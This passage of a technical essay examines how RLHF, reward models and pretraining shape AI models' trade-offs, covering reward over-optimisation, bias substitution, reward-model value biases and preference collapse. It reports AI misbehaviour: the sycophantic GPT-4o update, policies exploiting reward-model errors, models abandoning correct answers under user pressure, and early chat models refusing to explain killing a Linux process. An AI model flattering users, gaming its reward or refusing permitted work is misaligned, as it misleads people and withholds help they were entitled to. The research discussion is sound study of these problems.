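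OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. A few days after the release, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

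The episode is good evidence that a policy's balance between goals depends on how developers weight the reward signals. It is much weaker evidence of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI changed the reward rather than just training for longer on the same one. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with the thumbs signal removed.

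The OpenAI case also does not show that the policy failed to learn from people. The thumbs ratings were human judgements too, and the users in the trial liked the result. The policy may have reproduced fairly faithfully how people weigh approval against honesty when they rate an answer on the spot. If so, it did learn human trade-offs, but from quick reactions that OpenAI later decided it had trusted too much.

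### Rare errors and the KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely. The paper writes the learned score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is an output's true value and *X* is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly larger errors become rare among the reference policy's outputs. Errors are light-tailed if this happens at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it happens more slowly than any exponential.

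Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*². The reference policy then produces an error above 10,000 about once in 100 million outputs. A policy that does so once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01, because it behaves like the reference policy the other 999 times. A policy that produces an error above a million once in 100,000 outputs gets the same gain with a KL divergence below 0.0002. If the chance of an error above *t* were instead e^(−*t*), either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10.

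The theorem generalises this example. If the reference policy's scores have a finite average and are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that score while staying within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it, however high its score. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore make the score almost useless as a guide to true value. Such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing as developers weakened the penalty.

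They also prove a more hopeful result. If true value and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. (The proof also assumes that the scores have a continuous distribution.)

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would receive extreme scores. A policy that used the best text they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise its average score by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible text.

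Even with light-tailed errors, the hopeful result probably doesn't apply, because it assumes that errors are independent of true value, which is unlikely in real reward models. In the web shop, fixes with more tests may really be better on average while also receiving too much credit for their tests. The KL penalty also offers no general protection against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so well with imperfect rewards. Part of the explanation may be that current reward models make few extreme errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting policy, so the effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

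### Correcting one bias and creating another

If a reward model overrates one feature, a developer can subtract points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that the policy may then exploit another feature that the reward model overrates. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs of 600 steps at each setting.

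| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Sycophancy, shown in the last row, did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that pressure to be brief removes hedges such as "I'm not sure", and that reward models tend to rate confident answers more highly. If so, a penalty meant to balance detail against brevity also upset the balance between confidence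 and honesty about uncertainty.

The results support the warning better than they support this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open questions was 24 percentage points with no penalty and 43 with the largest one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 added points and higher confidence for only 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the policy's outputs earned more reward for sounding confident, or whether the policy refused more questions. Multiple-choice accuracy held up, which counts against a general loss of ability, but those questions need only a single-letter answer. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the largest penalty ran from 29% to 52%.

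Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set alone can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new bias or removes something useful, even if the true value of every answer in the set is known. In their proof, the same corrected reward model can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the reference policy. A developer therefore needs to compare the outputs of policies optimised against the reward model before and after the correction, and track other features as well as the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a new bias.

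They also tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across a whole test set, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy improves by choosing among answers to the same prompt, and among those answers, four of the five corrected models tended to score shorter ones higher. For three of those four, the link between length and score was stronger than before the correction.

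### Stopping early and collecting new comparisons

None of this means that a deployed policy must be badly balanced. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so developers can stop training near the peak. They can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, which reduces the errors that come from unfamiliar outputs. If the developer divides the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and refreshes the reward model each time, Gao and colleagues predict a final gold score of

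$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement of a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. This prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It also cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

Stopping optimisation at the right time requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. Gao and colleagues could use the gold score for this, but OpenAI's evaluations and user trials looked good just before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. New comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but they don't correct preferences that the raters themselves would regret. The thumbs ratings were new feedback from real users, and they probably made the sycophancy worse.

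Developers have nevertheless corrected several imbalances after they became visible. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic model within days. In 2023, some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on Linux because they treated the word as a sign of violence. Lambert reports that such refusals have become less prominent, and that the accepted remedy is to change the training data. He considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score never fully describes what people want. Assistants can still be well balanced if developers stop optimising before the errors dominate and repair the damage they notice.

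A well-balanced assistant may therefore owe much of its balance to its developers' corrections rather than to raters' comparisons. Poor balance isn't always a sign of over-optimisation either. Lambert attributes the early refusals partly to the developers' guidelines for selecting training data, which set the balance between safety and helpfulness that the models were supposed to learn.

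## The case that pretraining sets the balance before any feedback

The third view is that an assistant gets most of its balance between competing goals from the enormous amount of human text used to train its base model. In that text, people argue about bugs, give frank advice, tell white lies and explain why they cut corners. Raters' comparisons and developers' corrections come only after this training.

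The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model too. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the network on comparisons. Even if no rater ever compared a fix that renames half the variables in the web shop's code with one that leaves the names alone, the reward model will still score the renaming. That score will depend partly on what the network learned from programmers' writing during pretraining. Pretraining can therefore affect the policy both directly, since a KL penalty holds the policy near the language model it started as, and through the reward model that scores its outputs.

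### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six were based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Most came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for each Llama-based model and 256,000 for each Gemma-based one.

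The same developer trained two of the smaller reward models on the same preference data, building one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

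To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things, people or concepts they ranked higher. On average, two reward models ordered a random pair of the site's items the same way about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65% of pairs. Chance agreement would be 50%. Visitors ranked the universe first, but its average rank among the reward models was about 320th. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first, and one ranked "sports bra" first. The visitors were not a representative sample and they saw pictures, so their low agreement with the models is hard to interpret. The disagreement between reward models matters more here, because developers often treat models trained for similar aims as interchangeable.

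Scores also depended on how the researchers framed the question. When they asked for the greatest thing, scores differed more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only in five of the ten models. Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. Similarly, people choosing between an exciting but expensive holiday and a dull, safe one tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less able to tell bad answers apart because raters are normally asked which answer is better.

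The result that points most directly to pretraining is that most of the models gave higher scores to more frequent English words. After controlling for how positive each word is, the effect remained in five of the ten models for the question about "greatest", eight for "worst" and only two for "best". Predicting the next word requires a network to learn how common words are, whereas a reward model is supposed to measure quality. Christian and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes from the base model, but say it needs more study.

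An attempt to isolate the base model's influence was inconclusive. Reward models with the same base model ranked words more similarly, but most of this relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for leaderboard position. The three highest-placed models all used the largest Gemma, so leaderboard position and base model overlapped, and ten models were too few to separate their effects.

### Agency and communion

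Christian, Thompson and colleagues followed up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two broad kinds of human concern. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", relate to the pursuit of individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", relate to relationships with others. The researchers had the same ten reward models rank these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

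For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect something like a value and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers in both families. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

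The results were less clear with a second dictionary, of moral terms. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks "loyalty" highly as both the best and the worst thing may be scoring the word highly regardless of the question.

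If reward models inherit these differences, the language models they were built from should show them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that a small Gemma and a small Llama gave each of 82 nouns as the next word after the same questions. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the pretrained versions and the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The pretrained result matters more because the tuned versions already reflect their makers' choices about good answers.

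### Reading a reward from two language models

The difference between two language models can itself be written as a reward. With enough training, the penalised objective from the first section has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trained policy takes the reference policy's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the output's score. *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the score gives

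$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those answers. This is the equation behind DPO, but it applies even if neither model was trained from the other. For almost any two language models, some reward would have turned the first into the second, and that reward can be calculated from the ratio of their probabilities.

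Suppose one model answers the question about the greatest thing with "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 5% of the time, while another answers "love" 20% of the time and "freedom" 40%. With β set to 1, the natural logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's is −1.1 for "love" and 2.1 for "freedom". Turning the first model into the second would take a reward that scores "freedom" 3.2 points higher than "love".

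Very rare answers cause trouble, however. If one model gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a quadrillion, the logarithm of the ratio is about 7 in size, though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, *p* and *q*:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

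In the invented example, "freedom" now scores about 0.47, "love" about −0.44 and the code fragment close to zero. The researchers checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words were among the highest-scoring tokens.

They then calculated the reward that would turn the small tuned Gemma into the small tuned Llama. Of the 85,517 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion parameters) with a Llama model (1 to 70 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

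This part of the work describes the difference between the language models vividly, but it adds little independent evidence of inheritance because it uses the same kind of probabilities in another form. It also does not show that Meta rewarded freedom, because the calculation would give this kind of reward even if the whole difference came from the choice of web pages for pretraining.

### How much preference data removes the difference

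Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own in pairs, one from the small tuned Gemma and one from the small tuned Llama. Within each pair, they kept the comparisons and all training settings identical, and they fitted the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons and other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection.

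With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed gradually for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Both models had moved towards the middle. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". The comparisons had evidently shifted the models' scores for these values, but not enough to erase their different starting points.

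In the separate collection, more data narrowed the overall gap between Gemma and Llama on agency and communion, which became small with about 100,000 comparisons. The researchers tested no other values in these experiments, and warn that removing differences across many values at once may take more data. The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen 2.5, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap from the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Some reward models from another developer still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that developer had added a term to preserve the network's ability to generate text, which could also have preserved its leanings.

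Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training cannot readily overcome the biases of pretraining. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that the amount of data needed to overcome those biases varies greatly with the base model and the training method. The experiments may also understate how much reward models inherit from pretraining, because they detect only differences between base models. If Gemma, Llama and Qwen share a bias, perhaps because their makers trained them on much of the same web text, the experiments would not detect it, since two reward models can agree perfectly with each other without either agreeing with the raters.

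One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a policy will behave. Whether a reward model scores "love" above "freedom" does not determine how it will score a page of advice that must be both kind and honest. The 2025 study also searched for longer high-scoring answers and found similar patterns, but many of these answers were ungrammatical strings that a policy would rarely write. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the reward models in either study. All ten are traditional models that output only a score, so the findings may not hold for newer ones that write out a judgement first.

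### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how pretraining influences language models themselves. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have described in people. Several of these biases involve trade-offs. Loss aversion, for example, concerns how large a gain someone needs before accepting the risk of a loss. To measure a bias, they gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in the detail that triggers it, such as an irrelevant number in a question about a budget, and scored the change in the model's answers from −1 to 1.

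They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose makers had fine-tuned them on different collections of instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned each base model on both collections, repeating each combination with three random seeds because chance in training also affects biases. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, models with the same data should have similar biases, whereas if they came from pretraining, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

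The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. A standard measure of how well a grouping fits is 1 when groups are compact and far apart and 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. An algorithm given no information about the models' training separated them almost entirely by base model. The pattern held for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned on two data collections. Still, 0.104 is low, so even models with the same base differed a good deal. T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, so the main experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining text.

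The word "planted" in the title needs some care too, because the base models themselves showed little bias on the examples that the researchers report in detail:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
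| Judging invalid arguments in the same way | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the bias appeared only during fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Their experiment shows that the base model influences which biases emerge, but they did not observe the latent bias directly. Their fine-tuning also trained models to imitate example answers and did not use a reward model.

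### The stage between pretraining and feedback

Other work attributes a larger role to fine-tuning on examples. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, measured how often a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, made a model abandon a correct answer. In four of five model families, the base model did so less than 4% as often as the tuned version. Qwen was the exception, possibly because its makers used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining text. For OLMo-2, whose makers released a copy after each stage, the rate rose from 5% to 58% during fine-tuning on examples, before any training on preferences. This form of deference therefore came mostly from fine-tuning on examples rather than from pretraining or a reward model, at least in that family.

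*Value Drifts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about opinions. It reports that fine-tuning on examples establishes a model's values and that the usual preference datasets barely change them, because the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values. When the researchers built comparisons in which the answers differed more, preference training could override what the examples had taught.

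The same base model can end up at opposite extremes. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of answers from each side. Among the resulting models' answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples removed a partisan leaning, but DPO on balanced data left it almost intact. However, the models had trained on reworded versions of the test questions, and in the main experiments the training data had less effect on questions it did not cover.

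Given these results, pretraining could still matter most on questions that later training data rarely covers. A few thousand examples can easily teach a model an explicit opinion. But a trade-off such as how many minutes of code review it is worth spending to prevent a crash probably comes up less often in fine-tuning data than in what programmers have written.

### Giving the reward model too much credit

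A policy may therefore make trade-offs as people do without having learned much of this from its reward model. Suppose a base model has learned from enough programmers' discussions to choose the thorough repair in 65% of ordinary cases and 14% of cases when the shop is down, the same rates as the developers in the earlier example. Suppose also that the reward model has learned nothing about this trade-off and gives both fixes equal scores. Equal scores leave the balance between them unchanged under the formula for the trained policy. The policy will match people in its rate, its spread and its response to context, and a researcher who looks only at the finished policy could easily conclude that RLHF had transmitted human preferences.

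Training with an accurate reward model would weaken the match with developers' choices, because the same human preference would count twice, once through the base model and once through the score. Those choices imply that the repair should score 0.6 points above the patch on ordinary days and 1.8 points below it during an outage. Training on these scores with β at 1 would raise the repair's share to 77% on ordinary days and cut it to about 3% during an outage.

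Feedback measurably changes policies. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on people's preferences with models without this training. The tuned models wrote longer answers and scored about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy and for seeking a relationship with the user. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama towards allowing the personal preference and Mistral towards following the norm. Because the makers used different data, either the base models or the tuning could have caused the opposite shifts. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that, in polite speech, the choice of base model had more lasting effects than the feedback data.

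To attribute a policy's trade-offs to the reward model, a researcher would at least need to measure them just before and just after reinforcement learning. A stronger test would start several policies from the same model and train each against a reward model fitted to a different set of comparisons. Raters would accept 10 minutes of review per prevented crash in one set and 60 in another. If the policies ended at clearly different rates, in the order that the raters' choices imply, the reward models would explain the difference. If all of them stayed close to the starting model's 30 minutes, their similarity to human developers would have come from earlier in training.

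## Copying the spread of human choices or maximising a score

A policy can fail to choose as people do even when its reward model is perfectly accurate and its training finds the best solution. The Bradley–Terry model turns the share of people who prefer an option into a score, but a policy trained to earn high scores does not, in general, choose that option with the same frequency.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the quick patch for the web shop on a busy afternoon and 30% prefer the thorough repair. The odds are 7 to 3, so an accurate reward model scores the patch ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, above the repair. For simplicity, assume the policy can produce only these two outputs.

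### Deriving the trained policy's choices

For a single prompt, let *p*ᵢ be the policy's probability of producing output *i*, *q*ᵢ the reference policy's probability and *r*ᵢ the output's score. Training with a KL penalty seeks the probabilities that add up to one and maximise

$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition on the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every *p*ᵢ is zero:

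$$r_i - \beta\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every output, *r*ᵢ − β log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) must be the same for every output too. Rearranging gives the formula behind DPO:

$$p_i \;\propto\; q_i\, e^{\,r_i/\beta}$$

The quantity *r*ᵢ − β log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) is a net score, the output's score minus a penalty for being more common than under the reference policy. Training shifts probability towards the patch while its net score is higher, which raises its penalty until the two net scores are equal. If the reference policy writes each fix half the time and β is 1, the net scores are equal when the policy writes the patch 70% of the time. The patch's net score is then 0.85 − ln(0.7/0.5) and the repair's is 0 − ln(0.3/0.5), which both come to 0.51.

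With only two outputs, the policy's odds of writing the patch are the reference odds multiplied by (7/3)^(1/β). The table shows the share of patches after training.

| Share of patches before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.99% |
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 99.95% |

The policy matches the raters in only two of the nine cases. A policy that already matched them before training overshoots at every value of β. A developer could choose β to suit one prompt, but the right value depends on the reference policy's starting share, which differs from prompt to prompt. The policy's preferences equal the reward model's when β is 1 and the reference policy gives every valid response the same probability (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*), but no language model meets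 the second condition.

### How a majority becomes nearly unanimous

Developers usually set β well below 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the typical range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the odds among raters to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. At 0.01, starting from an even reference, even a 51% majority would get its way 98% of the time. This is preference collapse, a term that Xiao and colleagues introduced. (The figures assume that developers use the Bradley–Terry scores as they are. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.)

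Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring policy writes the patch every time, however small the majority. The patch scores higher than the average of any mix of patches and repairs, so on average each training update favours it until no repairs are left. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected reward, whereas others had blamed weak regularisation or too little exploration. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposes changing the update so that each action receives only a finite amount of reinforcement.

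Collapse can therefore happen even when training works as intended. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to the distribution in the formula above. If that distribution is 99.98% patches, better data and more computing power only help the policy match it. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a score difference of 0.1 makes one output about 10⁴³ times as probable as another. Stopping training early keeps the policy from fully matching the target distribution, so real policies may be more varied than the formula predicts, but Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping does not remove the target's bias.

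*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but its proof shows only that every output the reference policy could produce keeps a probability above zero. At a β of 0.1, the repair's probability is about one in 4,800, which is probably too low to be much use to a developer who needs it.

The drawback of a larger β is that it preserves the reference policy's leanings as well as its variety. If the reference policy wrote the patch only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise this to 2.3%, although 70% of raters want it. Xiao and colleagues found that strong leanings were common. When they sampled two answers to a prompt from their Llama-2-7B reference model, one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the two were much more often close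 to even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If so, the comparison exaggerates how one-sided the reference model is, because a model may give any particular long repair a tiny probability and still write some repair quite often.

Experiments with verifiable rewards show the same tension between variety and score. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declines continuously without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a small Qwen model to compare the penalty, with β up to 0.3, with replaying correct solutions from earlier in training. On one group of tasks, where the starting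 model already gave varied solutions, the penalty kept nearly all the variety, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts, against 80% with replay. On another group, it solved 21% with the penalty and 82% with replay.

If the network can represent the ideal distribution exactly, verifiable rewards should in theory not change the balance between patch and repair when both pass the tests, however small β is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network cannot do this, a small β makes any gain in the share of correct outputs outweigh closeness to the reference policy. Training may then favour a policy that writes one kind of fix very reliably over one that writes both kinds and fails slightly more often. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

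### An objective that recovers the human spread

Xiao and colleagues worked backwards from the result they wanted. Suppose the policy receives, on top of each output's score, a bonus *R*(*p*) that depends only on its own probability of producing that output. The objective becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\,\big(r_i + R(p_i)\big)$$

By the same reasoning as before, the maximum requires *r*ᵢ plus the derivative of *p*ᵢ*R*(*p*ᵢ) to be the same for every output. For the policy to match the raters, *p*ᵢ must be proportional to *e* to the power *r*ᵢ, which means that *r*ᵢ equals log *p*ᵢ plus a constant. The derivative of *pR*(*p*) must therefore be −log *p* plus a constant, and integrating gives

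$$R(p) = -\log p + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{p}$$

Neither constant affects training. *C*₁ adds the same amount whatever the policy does, and so does *C*₂/*p*, because multiplying it by *p* leaves *C*₂ for each output. The only bonus of this kind that works is thus −log *p*, whose average is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of spread. The resulting preference-matching objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

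In the example, training stops when the policy chooses the patch 70% of the time and the repair 30%, because the score plus bonus is then about 1.20 for both (0.85 − ln 0.7 for the patch and 0 − ln 0.3 for the repair). The policy's starting point doesn't affect this result, because the objective equals a constant minus the policy's KL divergence from the raters' shares. The usual KL penalty also contains an entropy bonus, but multiplies it by β and adds a term that moves the policy towards the reference policy.

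The objective produced gibberish when applied directly to language. It gives every possible string some probability, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. If a meaningless string scored 20 points below a good answer, it would be about 500 million times less probable, but a trillion such strings would together be 2,000 times more probable than the answer. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. A small model, OPT-1.3B, had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching.

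Their conditional version applies the preference-matching bonus only to outputs whose probability under the reference policy meets a threshold. Less probable outputs receive the ordinary KL penalty, which keeps nonsense rare. In theory, the policy then matches people's relative preferences among the outputs that meet the threshold. The researchers tested this on 112,000 training examples from a public collection of human preferences. To measure the mismatch, they sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and averaged the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for each pair and the reward model's predicted preference. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with β at 1.

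| Method | Mismatch | Average length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.1 | 0.96 |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.6 | 0.79 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The best setting reduced the mismatch by about 30%. Xiao and colleagues also report a 41% reduction for OPT-1.3B, but with β at 0.1. With β at 1, the value their theory requires, the reduction for that model was 24%.

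A large mismatch remained, and the answers more than doubled in length. Entropy fell, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. The thresholds raise a question about the theory, since a full answer almost never has a probability as high as 0.1. The software presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens, and matching people on each token would not guarantee matching them on whole answers. The experiments compared the policy with a reward model, not with people, so they do not show that its choices became more human.

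Slocum and colleagues keep the pull towards the reference policy but give the entropy bonus a separate weight, α. With two outputs, the trained policy's odds are the reference odds to the power β/α, multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/α. Standard RLHF sets α equal to β. If α is 1, β is 0.1 and the reference policy writes the patch 70% of the time, the trained policy writes it 72% of the time, compared with 99.99% under standard RLHF with the same β.

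They tested a version of this based on DPO. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor, a model trained with ordinary DPO kept using the name Amelia, while the new method produced more varied names and plots. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text, soon introduced non-words. On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10%, but ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. The new method worked best with α between β and the value that would match people exactly, because quality fell as α rose further.

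GX-Chen and colleagues avoid collapse without reproducing human shares. They adjust the rewards so that all outputs above a quality threshold become equally probable, which would give a 50/50 split if both fixes qualified. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with direct predictions of which output people would prefer, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution can be a single response exactly when that response beats every other by majority vote, so this method also collapses when 70% of people prefer one of two options. *MaD-RL* (2026) describes rewards that train a policy to match shares developers have already chosen. It does this by counting how often the policy currently gives each answer, which suits questions with a short list of answers better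 than open-ended repairs.

### Whether a policy should copy the spread

Even when the disagreement is real, copying the spread can give fewer people what they need than always making the majority choice, though it may seem fairer to the minority. Suppose 70% of developers need the patch, 30% need the repair, and the assistant cannot tell who is asking. If it always writes the patch, 70% of developers get what they need. If it chooses at random in the raters' proportions, only 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because many patches go to developers who need repairs and many repairs go to developers who need patches.

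Copying the spread helps when people see several outputs. If developers could choose from four independent drafts, a policy that copies the spread would give 92% of them the fix they need, while the collapsed policy would give it to 70%. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about a geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less popular technique works, a collapsed policy may fail however many times it tries.

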